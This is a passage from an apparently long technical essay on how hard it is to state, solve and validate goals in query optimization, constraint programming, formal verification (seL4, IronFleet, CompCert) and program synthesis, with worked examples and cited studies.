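| Employees, jobs, departments | 100,000 + 100,000 + 2,000 | 202,000 |
| Employees, departments, jobs | 100,000 + 100,000 + 1,000 | 201,000 |
| Jobs, employees, departments | 50 + 2,000 + 2,000 | 4,050 |
| Departments, employees, jobs | 500 + 1,000 + 1,000 | 2,500 |

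The worst of these orders takes about 80 times as much work as the best. The table's figures apply when the system looks up the matching rows separately for each row it already has. System R could also go through two tables in parallel if both were in order of the column that joins them. This would halve the work of starting with the employees, but that would still be about 40 times the work of starting with the departments.

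The real optimizer didn't simply count rows. It predicted the cost of each plan with this formula:

cost = pages fetched + W × rows retrieved

A page is a block of stored data, and W is an adjustable weight for processor work relative to the time spent fetching pages. The optimizer predicted both from stored statistics, such as the number of rows in a table and the number of different values in an index. If an indexed column had 100 different values, the optimizer estimated that a condition such as "city = Denver" would select one row in 100. Without an index, it used a default guess of one in ten. For "greater than" conditions on text, the default was one in three. Selinger and colleagues attached "no significance" to this number except that it should be larger than the guess for "equals" and smaller than a half.

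A database can join n tables in n! orders, but the optimizer doesn't have to evaluate them all. Once the system has joined a set of tables, the best way to add another does not depend on the order in which it joined the earlier ones. The optimizer therefore finds the way to read each table that takes the least work, then does the same for joining each pair, each set of three, and so on. It keeps a plan that takes more work only if the rows come out in a useful order, such as by department number. For ten tables, it works through at most 1,024 subsets instead of 3,628,800 orders.

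When it can, System R's optimizer also skips orders that combine two tables with no condition linking them, such as departments and jobs, because this usually produces a long list of meaningless pairs. In the Denver example, this rule excludes a better plan. There are only five Denver departments and one clerk job, so a system without the rule could pair them first and then fetch the employees, reading 50 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,550 rows.

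In preliminary tests, Selinger and colleagues found that the optimizer picked the best path in a large majority of cases, although its predictions of how much work each path would take were often wrong in absolute terms. Planning a join of two tables took about as much work as 5 to 20 retrievals from the database, and a program could reuse the plan each time it ran. They concluded that a database system could support a language like SQL with performance comparable to more procedural languages. Widom (1999) wrote in a review of the paper that twenty years later people were "still using it as a coding spec".

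### When the estimates are wrong

The optimizer's choice is only as good as its estimates of how many rows each step will produce. Suppose the company has its headquarters in Denver, and the five departments there employ 60,000 people. The optimizer still estimates 1,000, so it starts with the departments, and the system reads 120,500 rows. Starting with the jobs would have meant reading 4,050.

Such surprises are common in real data. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues loaded the film database IMDb into five database systems and wrote 113 queries with 3 to 16 joins each. They compared each system's estimate of the number of rows at every stage with the true number. Estimates for single tables were mostly good. But in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system, 16% of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more after one join, 32% after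 two and 52% after three. Even the best of the five systems was off by that much in 36% of cases after three joins, and all five routinely produced thousandfold errors.

Much of the trouble comes from treating conditions as independent. If one car in ten is a Honda and one in a hundred is an Accord, an optimizer that multiplies the two fractions will estimate that one car in a thousand is a Honda Accord. But every Accord is a Honda, so the right fraction is one in a hundred. Conditions on different tables can also be related. For example, actors born in Paris are more common in French films than in other films.

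To measure the harm these errors do, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL so that they could give its optimizer the true numbers in place of its own estimates. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on the experiment, reports that most queries ran at about the same speed as before, but a substantial fraction ran dramatically faster. With PostgreSQL's own estimates, roughly 10% of the queries had failed to finish in a reasonable time. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) finds a similar pattern on the same benchmark, where just 20 badly planned queries doubled the total running time. Leis and colleagues do not claim that their queries represent real workloads, but they see no good reason for a database system to handle them badly.

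Machine learning has improved the estimates in experiments, but by 2025 few companies had adopted it, because the learned estimators took a lot of computation to train and run, adapted poorly to changing data and behaved unpredictably. People therefore keep some of the control. They decide which indexes to create, and IBM's DB2 lets them specify what fraction of the rows a condition will select. Some systems can record how columns are related, but Leis and colleagues found that these features were either off by default or not fully automatic. This work is much safer than placing cuts in a Prolog program, because bad advice to an optimizer makes a query slow without making its answer wrong.

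### Valid queries with the wrong meaning

The optimizer takes over solving but leaves stating and validating to the user. Phyllis Reisner and her colleagues at IBM studied how people state queries by teaching SEQUEL to university students. *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (Shneiderman, 1978) reports that on the simpler types of query, students who could not program scored better than 70% correct and those who could scored better than 80%. These scores are respectable for beginners, but a company could hardly rely on reports if a fifth of them answered the wrong question. *SEQUEL 2* (Chamberlin, Astrahan and colleagues, 1976), which Reisner co-wrote, reports that the tests also identified several features that were hard to learn, and that the designers changed the language as a result.

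The improved language still had traps. The condition NAME = 'JOB' selects people called Job, whereas NAME = JOB selects people whose name is the same as their job title. To count the different jobs in a department, the user has to ask for a count of UNIQUE jobs, because without that word ten clerks count as ten jobs. An employee with no recorded salary appears neither in a list of those who earn more than $15,000 nor in a list of those who earn $15,000 or less. A manager who combines the two lists may not notice that anyone is missing.

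The system can reject a misspelled query, but these queries are all valid and produce plausible results. Shneiderman expected the main difficulty in debugging queries to be noticing the mistake, and asked, "how are users to know that there is a bug?" A machine can repair some mistakes because they follow patterns. Welty (1985), in *Correcting User Errors in SQL*, compared 40 people whose system corrected specific kinds of error with 39 people who had no such help, and found that the correction improved performance by 26%.

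Laboratory studies may also overestimate how well users do. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* covers 1,081 queries that people wrote during 87 work tasks. The users did much worse than laboratory studies had led the researchers to expect, partly because real work was more complex and partly because graders in the laboratory had been optimistic. The study also compared SQL with a system that accepted English, and found that English took less effort but SQL did better on a variety of measures. In a small experiment, Shneiderman found that people asked about as many answerable questions in English as in an artificial query language, but significantly more questions that the database had no data to answer, a problem that better handling of English would not have solved.

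### A small constraint problem

A query selects from existing data, but in constraint programming the machine has to construct the answer, such as a timetable or a delivery plan. In *Holy Grail Redux*, Freuder (2007) restated the goal he had set for the field ten years earlier: "The user states a problem; the computer solves it."

The user describes a problem with variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. This description is called a model. Take the magic square, a grid of nine cells that must contain the numbers 1 to 9, once each, so that every row, column and diagonal has the same total:

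```
a b c
d e f
g h i
```

The nine cells are the variables, and each has the domain 1 to 9. One constraint requires all the cells to be different, and others require the eight lines to have equal totals. Only eight of the 362,880 ways of arranging the numbers are magic squares.

A solver alternates between guessing and propagation. In propagation, it uses a constraint to remove values that can no longer work, then checks whether the smaller domains let other constraints remove more. Propagation achieves little at first with the model above. If the solver guesses that a is 1, it can remove 1 from the other cells but nothing else, because the total for each line is still unknown.

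A person can work that out. The nine numbers add up to 45 and fill three rows, so every line must total 15. The four lines through the centre therefore total 60. They cover each cell once and the centre three more times, so 60 = 45 + 3e, and e is 5. Constraint programmers call such facts implied constraints, because they follow from the original model and exclude no solutions. With these two added, the solver gets much further:

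1. Since e is 5, cells on opposite sides of the centre add up to 10.
2. The solver guesses that a is 1, so i is 9. Now b + c must be 14, and since b is at most 8, c is at least 6. In the same way, g is at least 6. But c and g must add up to 10, so the guess was wrong.
3. The solver guesses that a is 2, so i is 8. Now b + c and d + g must both be 13. The numbers left are 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so c and g must each be 4, 6, 7 or 9. They add up to 10, so one is 4 and the other is 6.
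4. If c is 4, the other cells follow, and the rows are 2 9 4, 7 5 3 and 6 1 8.

### Equivalent models, unequal work

The two models of the magic square have exactly the same solutions, but the second requires much less guessing from the solver. Kowalski's greatest common divisor example had a similar gap between a definition and a fast method, and in both cases a person closed the gap with a little mathematics.

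Symmetry is another source of wasted work. All eight magic squares are rotations or reflections of one another, so a solver that has ruled out 1 in one corner may go on to rule it out in the other three. The user can prevent this by requiring a to be the smallest corner and c to be less than g, which leaves a single solution. But symmetry breaking adds requirements that are not part of the user's goal. If someone later asks for a square with 8 in the top left corner, the solver will find none, although two of the original eight squares have it.

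The choice of variables also matters. The magic square could instead have a variable for each number, whose value is the cell that the number goes in. The total of a row would then depend on where all nine numbers are, rather than on three cells, so the solver could deduce much less from placing one number. In the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, choosing any eight of the 64 squares gives about 4.4 billion possibilities. A model with one variable per row, whose value is the queen's column, has 16.8 million, because the variables already ensure that no two queens share a row.

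Even the wording of one constraint can greatly affect how much searching a solver has to do. Suppose a school has to schedule eleven exams at different times and has only ten time slots. If the model requires each pair of exams to differ, a solver that examines one pair at a time detects no conflict until it has placed nine exams and has one slot left for the other two. It can reach that dead end in 3,628,800 ways. A single "all different" constraint lets the solver compare the number of exams with the number of slots and detect immediately that no schedule is possible. O'Sullivan (2010), in *Automated Modelling and Solving in Constraint Programming*, calls this the classic global constraint, meaning one that covers a whole group of variables. Specialists had to design its filtering algorithm, but only once, so users only have to know that the constraint exists and recognize where it applies.

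### Moving the burden to the machine

O'Sullivan wanted software to do more of this modelling. Charnley, Colton and Miguel, for instance, had already built a system that conjectures implied constraints, proves them with a theorem prover and keeps those that speed up the search in trials. But generating good candidates was extremely difficult, and O'Sullivan noted that it was hard to tell without running a new model whether it would be faster.

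Choosing a solver proved easier to automate. CPHydra, which O'Sullivan describes, had three solvers and 30 minutes for each problem in a 2008 competition. It divided the time among the solvers according to how they had done on similar problems, and it beat each of the three in every category.

Other researchers tried to automate stating the problem. In constraint acquisition, the user labels examples as solutions or non-solutions, and the machine infers the constraints. This helps people who can recognize a bad timetable but can't list everything that makes it bad. The methods that O'Sullivan reviewed needed an expert to label examples or answer questions, and they learned only one particular problem at a time. A school could use them to learn the constraints on this year's timetable, but not a general model of timetabling that it could reuse in other years.

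Freuder judged the field's progress towards his goal "disappointing" because most research had gone into faster algorithms instead of making constraint programs easier to write and use. He called for better tools to acquire a correct model, automate modelling and solving, and explain success and failure. These would form a cycle in which explanations help the user correct the model. In this report's terms, the field had concentrated on solving, while users had trouble with stating and validating.

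### What paid for the success

Databases came closer to Freuder's goal than constraint programming did, partly because their users asked for less. Shneiderman pointed out that languages meeting Codd's standard of completeness still could not list everyone who works under a manager at all levels. That query needs the same recursion as the ancestor rule, which can send Prolog into an endless loop. SQL added recursive queries later, but without them every query on a finite database terminates. The optimizer can also reorder joins freely, because their order doesn't change which rows they return.

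Database designers also knew fairly well what makes a plan slow. Guy Lohman of IBM, quoted in a retrospective by Leis and colleagues, put the cost model's error at no more than 30% once the number of rows is known. Even if the row estimates are bad, they let the optimizer compare thousands of plans before it runs any. Constraint programmers had no comparable formula in 2010, which helps explain why they had to experiment with different models while database users could usually leave their queries as written.

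This is strong evidence that some difficulty disappears instead of moving. An optimizer, like Fortran's compiler, takes a few specialists a lot of work to build, but everybody can then use it. Codd's user doesn't have to write a longer request when somebody rearranges the files.

Inspecting the answers also helped, but only to a limited extent. A user can spot someone who doesn't belong in a list of Denver clerks, but can't tell from the list alone that a clerk is missing. Constraint models have the same weakness. If the user leaves out the "all different" constraint, the solver could put 1 in every cell of the magic square, which anybody would notice. But if the user forgets one of the diagonals, the result may look right until somebody adds up that diagonal. If the user includes an unnecessary constraint, the solver may report that no solution exists, which leaves nothing to inspect. Language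 models can now draft a constraint model from a prose description, which spares people much of the notation, but the solver still enforces only the constraints it is given, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

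## Formal specification: the cost of writing and trusting the statement

Query optimizers and constraint solvers use a statement of the goal to find an answer. In formal specification, people use the statement to judge a program that somebody has usually written by hand. They describe in a mathematical language what the program must do, then prove that it does. Because the machine doesn't have to find the program, it is easier to see how much work goes into writing the statement and how far people can trust it.

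### Proving a small program

Consider a program that computes the integer square root of i, which is the largest whole number r whose square is no greater than i. Its precondition, meaning what must hold of the input before the program runs, is that i is a whole number and not negative. Its postcondition is r² ≤ i < (r + 1)². If i is 10, then r must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The program simply counts upwards:

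```
r := 0
while (r + 1)² ≤ i:
    r := r + 1
```

In 1969 Tony Hoare, the inventor of quicksort, published a set of rules for proving things about such programs. The basic formula is the Hoare triple:

{P} S {Q}

It means that if P is true before the statement S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The rule for assignments works backwards. To find out what must be true before "r := r + 1", take the condition wanted afterwards and replace r with r + 1:

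{(r + 1)² ≤ i} r := r + 1 {r² ≤ i}

A loop can run any number of times, so the proof also needs an invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Here r² ≤ i will do:

1. At the start r is 0, and 0 ≤ i by the precondition.
2. A pass begins only if (r + 1)² ≤ i. By the triple above, r² ≤ i is then true at the end of the pass.
3. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and the loop's test has just failed, so i < (r + 1)². Together these are the postcondition.
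4. The loop does stop, because r grows by one in each pass and its square can't exceed i.

The proof covers every possible input, which testing could not do. But if the user wanted the nearest whole number, the program is wrong for 15, because it returns 3 and the square root is about 3.87. The proof also holds only if numbers have no upper limit, and a typical 32-bit variable can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If i is that number, the loop reaches the right answer, 46,340, and then computes 46,341², which is too large to store. On many machines the result wraps round to a negative number, so the loop's test succeeds and the loop keeps going.

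### Three descriptions of one kernel

An operating system is supposed to keep running and responding to events, so a single postcondition can't describe it. Engineers instead prove refinement, which means that a detailed version of the system does only what an abstract version allows. They define which states of the two versions correspond, then show that for each step of the detailed version, the abstract version can take a step that leads to a corresponding state.

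In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a proof of this kind for a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. They wrote three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches queues from the highest priority to the lowest and idles only if it finds nothing ready. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

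A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification, much as the empty list satisfies "in ascending order". The executable specification rules this out. The abstract specification was deliberately loose so that the more detailed levels could set the scheduling policy.

| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | About 4 person-months |
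| Executable specification | 5,700 lines in the language Haskell, or 13,000 after automatic translation for the proof tool | About 2 person-years, plus 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines, plus 600 of assembly code | About 2 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs | About 20 person-years |

About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 went into the proof for seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years including its proof, twice the standard estimate for building one without a proof.

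According to the table, stating the goal took four months and the proof took 11 years. But the team kept revising the statement as they worked on the proof. Connecting the abstract specification to the executable one led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes were related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The time recorded for the proof therefore includes some of the work of stating the goal. Four-fifths of the effort in connecting the two specifications went into invariants, such as the condition that the idle thread is always in the idle state and no other thread ever is.

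Use and testing had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but these could often crash the kernel or create a security hole. For example, the code compared a signal from the interrupt controller with the wrong value for "no interrupt".

The effort required for later changes depended on how many invariants they disturbed. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. A faster way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

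### "Conditions apply"

When Klein and colleagues presented the kernel, their opening slide claimed "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to the words "conditions apply". They assumed that the following were correct:

- the C compiler
- the hardware
- the 600 lines of assembly code
- the handling of caches, which hold copies of data close to the processor
- the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel

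The proof therefore covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later shortened the list by adding a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C program, so anyone relying on that proof no longer has to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may access what. But Trustworthy Systems still lists the assembly code among its assumptions and warns that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties capture.

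Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification, and they agreed. But they argued that people can check the abstract specification more easily than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long when both are in the same notation. Whole classes of bugs, such as following a pointer that leads nowhere, are also impossible in the verified code.

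### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that came with machine-checked proofs. Each one keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a program interfered with the network and the disk, for instance by duplicating messages.

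| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol by which the computers agree | 0 | None, in more than eight months of searching |
| The layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi discarded its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported any program as verified |
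| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once |

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer involved a false environment assumption, meaning that the system was guaranteed to behave correctly only under a condition on the outside world that did not hold. Chapar's algorithm relied on a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the connecting code used a type of connection that can lose or repeat them. One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from the verified program itself. A computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could make another run out of a particular kind of memory, which the proof did not cover. The square root program fails on large numbers for a similar reason.

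The IronFleet program discarded repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, which showed that the specification did not require it. IronFleet's developers agreed, but they did not consider the omission a bug because they understood the standard they were aiming for differently. No proof could settle that disagreement, since it was about what the system ought to do.

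For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in protocols, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Jones, 2017), a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected that a fair comparison would give another technique the same resources and see which produced more reliable software. That would be the right test of whether verification is worth the effort. The study is better evidence of where bugs remain after verification, although 16 bugs in three prototypes are too few to give precise proportions.

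A larger experiment on compilers had a similar outcome. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning.

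One of these compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. The wrong translations came from parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. The researchers found no bugs in its middle stages, where a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster, but they found such bugs in all the other compilers. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes them calling this "striking". They spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong translations.

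Csmith remained useful to CompCert's developers. A commenter on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, apparently one of them, wrote that Csmith had found missing cases in a later version, where the compiler stopped with an internal error instead of producing a faulty program.

### Where accidents begin

Bugs in the specification were a small minority in Fonseca and colleagues' study, but these specifications came from experts who were writing them for a proof. In ordinary engineering, bad specifications seem to cause more of the trouble. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined accidents and other incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes of 34 incidents:

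| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system went into service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A proof that the system met its specification could have prevented some or all of the five incidents due to design and implementation, but none of the 15 due to the specification. These figures are rough. Somebody had to choose one primary cause for each incident, and even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share caused by specifications could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The sample was probably not random, since the booklet used the incidents to teach engineers about avoidable failures. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, though the HSE maintained in 2003 that its lessons still applied.

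In "Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems" (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied a larger sample, 387 software errors from the spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the system needed in order to work, or because people had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. These causes resemble the gaps in IronFleet's specification and the false assumptions about the network in Chapar. But engineers found all these errors while testing the assembled software and the whole system. Programmers had presumably removed many simple coding mistakes by then, which would make errors in the requirements look more common than they were. The sample was also limited to spacecraft from one laboratory.

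### Should a specification run?

If many failures start in the specification, people need a good way to validate it. Kowalski thought running it would help. In 1989 Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued against this in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*. Fuchs (1992) summarized their objections and tried to refute them in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*.

Hayes and Jones argued that a specification language is less expressive if it is restricted to what a machine can run. They also thought implementers would be tempted to copy the structure of a runnable specification even where it made for a bad program. Such a specification might produce one particular result where the user would accept several, and running it on a few cases reveals much less than proving that it has some general property.

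Fuchs translated their examples into a logic programming language. His integer square root program tried 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number met the postcondition above. His program for sorting records by a numerical key returned both acceptable orders when two records had the same key, so a runnable specification doesn't have to settle on one result. Such searches are slow, but Fuchs only wanted to try out the specification, and he expected somebody to write or derive a faster program later.

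Fuchs's translation of another example changed its meaning. Hamming numbers are the natural numbers with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. There are infinitely many, so he added an upper limit. With a limit of 20, his version listed thirteen numbers, starting with 2. It left out 1, which meets the definition because it has no prime factors. This counts against Fuchs's claim that he could make such specifications run without essentially changing them. But it also supports his case for running them, because the missing number is much easier to notice in the output than in the rules.

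Fuchs could not run every example from Hayes and Jones. They specified the square root of x as any number within 0.01 of a real number r for which r² = x, which gives no way of finding r. Fuchs replied that a good specification should show how to construct its result. In effect, he accepted that executable specifications can express less, but argued that this does no harm. He also conceded that a few test cases can't establish how a system behaves in general, and that being able to run a specification does little to help verify the final program.

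The two sides were therefore mainly arguing about validation. Fuchs's best argument is that only the users know what they want, and many of them can't judge a formula but can judge how a system behaves, especially its screens and menus. IronFleet is evidence for Hayes and Jones's position. Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap in its specification by proving that, for a simple counter, it allowed a single request to produce any count. Someone running a few examples might never have seen a request take effect twice.

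The seL4 team used both methods, with Haskell as their executable specification language (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009, *Experience Report*). Before writing the kernel in C, they connected the Haskell version to simulated hardware and ran real programs on it, which helped them settle the design. They had tested this version relatively well, but the proof uncovered a surprising number of simple typing errors. The C programmers also followed its structure closely, as Hayes and Jones would have predicted. Here this helped, because it made the C code much easier to verify. That part of the proof took less than three person-years, compared with eight for the part connecting the two specifications.

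Better solvers have since weakened the objection that abstract specifications are impractical to run. *Agile Specifications* (2009) suggested that twenty years of progress might let programmers mix ordinary code with logical statements and execute both.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked verification more broadly in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians need more than a proof to believe a theorem. Mathematicians become confident in a theorem if it survives being explained to colleagues, simplified, used in other work and proved in new ways. Kempe's mistaken proof about map colouring, for example, stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs could never go through this process, because such proofs are long, shallow and extremely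 boring. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote. People would therefore have to accept such a proof on blind faith or not at all.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) predicted that no automatic verifier would ever approve a real system. However often a programmer corrected a program and resubmitted it, "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" The proofs of seL4 and CompCert have refuted this. The seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, but nobody has to read them, because the proof tool can export the proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Readers can then trust that one checker instead of thousands of individual steps. Many people can examine the checker, and it can check other proofs too.

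De Millo and colleagues also saw no reason to believe that a proof would carry over to even a slightly different program. The seL4 team's experience contradicts this for small, self-contained changes. But the team spent a person-year on a change to less than 5% of the code, so the worry had some basis.

De Millo and colleagues' argument about the statement has held up better. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other requires an informal step. They thought this was self-evident, but it proved controversial. They added that a proof is worth something only if the specification and the program are independent. In practice people adjust each to fit the other, so both may contain the same mistake. This concern applies to seL4, where many of the changes to the specifications were made to simplify the proof. The best protection is to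 have someone who did not take part read the final specification, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet's.

That is realistic only if the specification is reasonably short. De Millo and colleagues mentioned the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for travelling uphill and downhill. A full specification of that program would have to contain every rate. A proof could show that the program applied the rates correctly, but not that a clerk had copied them correctly. Verification is more useful for compilers and kernels, where a fairly compact statement specifies the behaviour of a lot of intricate code.

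Supporters of verification denied promising certainty. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how a physical computer will behave. Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), accusing him of attacking a parody, since papers in the field carefully described the limits of such proofs. Fetzer answered that leading figures, including Hoare, had written as if certainty were the goal. The two sides were closer on substance than their tone suggests, and the list of assumptions published with seL4 is consistent with both positions.

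The argument about cost has lasted longer. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveyed verified systems in use and reported considerable disagreement about whether formal verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects.

### Specifying the design only

Some engineers avoid most of the effort by specifying a design without proving anything about the code. "How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods" (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how Amazon's engineers did this. They specified their designs in TLA+, a language based on simple set theory and logic, and checked them with a model checker. A model checker works through all the states a small version of the design can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. In the design of DynamoDB, a database service, it found a bug that could lose customers'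 data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and the shortest sequence of events leading to it had 35 steps.

Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers could learn enough TLA+ to get useful results in two or three weeks. To write a specification, they started by asking what has to go right, which they found less error-prone than imagining everything that might go wrong. Having a specification also gave them enough confidence to make performance optimizations they would otherwise have considered too risky. This is good evidence that stating a goal precisely can be worth the effort even if no machine turns the statement into a program. But the evidence comes from enthusiasts describing their own projects, with no comparison group. They also said they did not know whether the finished code matched the design.

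Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, illustrates that gap. It has a formal specification in TLA+, but many companies use implementations that have no proof of their own. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) discusses bugs in such programs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs that specifications don't prevent, but it also credits the specification with sparing programmers far more bugs. The specification covers only the core of the protocol, so the rest of each program is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

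## Program synthesis from logical specifications

The abstract specification of seL4 would allow a scheduler that never runs anything. This did no harm because the C programmers knew what a scheduler should do. In program synthesis, a machine writes the program from the specification, so no programmer fills such gaps with common sense. But if the synthesis succeeds, nobody has to write the code or a separate proof that it is correct.

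### Finding a program in a proof

A constructive proof that every list has a sorted version shows how to find that version, not just that it exists, so a program can follow the same steps. Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute automated this idea in QA3, a theorem prover based on resolution, the kind of inference that Prolog later used. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes how QA3 attached a blank for the answer to the statement it was trying to prove. Each step that determined something about the answer filled in part of the blank, and by the end of the proof the blank contained a program.

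A proof can also establish that one of two answers is right without showing which. Green therefore gave QA3 axioms for a conditional, so that the programs it wrote could test which case applied. His simplest sorting problem, putting two different numbers in increasing order, needed a conditional. QA3 produced the right program, which returns the pair unchanged if it is already in order and otherwise reverses it. But Green had defined "sorted" by those same two cases, so the definition already contained most of the program.

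Sorting a whole list was much harder. Green specified it with the two familiar conditions and limited it to lists without repeats. He also supplied:

- the name of the program and the number of its inputs
- a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, with an axiom stating what the function does
- the induction hypothesis, which was that the program already sorts the list correctly once its first number is removed

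QA3 still failed to write the program in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand. He then reformulated the problem with different axioms, and QA3 succeeded. Its program is a form of insertion sort that sorts all but the first number in the list, then inserts that number into the result. Green's hints already contained most of that idea.

Users also had to guide the search. They limited the length of proofs and the size of formulas, and several rewrote parts of QA3's search strategy. Green estimated that each change took about a day. SRI's *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated proposal for further work, called the performance of early synthesizers "unimpressive when compared with that of a human being". It attributed this partly to weak theorem provers, and also criticized the unnatural language in which people had to state their problems.

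### Where the branches and the recursion come from

Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger worked out a method that needed fewer hints in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978), which appeared in a journal in 1980. One of their examples was a program div(i, j) that finds how many times j goes into i:

find y such that, for some z, i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j

given that 0 ≤ i and 0 < j

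Here y is the quotient and z is the remainder. The method keeps a list of goals and records, beside each goal, the output that would be correct if the goal were true. It also needs two rules that define multiplication, 0·v = 0 and (u + 1)·v = u·v + v.

1. The rule for 0·v applies if y is 0. The goal becomes i = z and 0 ≤ z < j. Taking z to be i leaves only i < j to prove, so the output 0 is correct whenever i < j.
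2. The rule for (u + 1)·v applies to the original goal if y is one more than some number y₁. After subtracting j from both sides, the goal is i − j = y₁·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.
3. This is the original goal with i − j in place of i. The method therefore adds an induction hypothesis, that div gives the right answer for smaller inputs. So y₁ can be div(i − j, j), and the output is div(i − j, j) + 1.
4. The hypothesis applies only if i − j is a legal input and smaller than i. It is smaller because j is positive, and it is legal whenever j ≤ i.
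5. Either i < j or j ≤ i, so the two outputs together cover every case:

div(i, j) = if i < j then 0, else div(i − j, j) + 1

The branch comes from joining two partial proofs, and the recursion comes from the induction. For 7 and 3, the program computes div(4, 3) + 1, then div(1, 3) + 2, and returns 2. If the method records z instead of y, the same proof produces a program for the remainder.

This method forms an induction hypothesis when a new goal repeats the original goal with a different input, whereas Green had to write the hypothesis himself. But Manna and Waldinger had not implemented the method. They gave some rules for avoiding useless steps but did not say how a machine should choose among the useful ones, which is the problem of control again. The derivation looks short because a person picked the right rule each time. DEDALUS, the working synthesizer they described in *Synthesis*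 (Manna and Waldinger, 1979), could not derive this program.

The postcondition also has to be complete. If the user forgets to require z < j, then 0 satisfies the specification as a quotient for every input, with i as the remainder. The proof ends after the first step, and the synthesized program always returns 0. A programmer given the same specification would probably have written ordinary division.

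Even the complete specification sets no limit on how long the program takes. Dividing a billion by three with this program takes 333,333,333 recursive calls, while long division takes about ten steps. To get the faster method, someone would have to supply different rules or guide the proof towards it.

### A week on the domain theory

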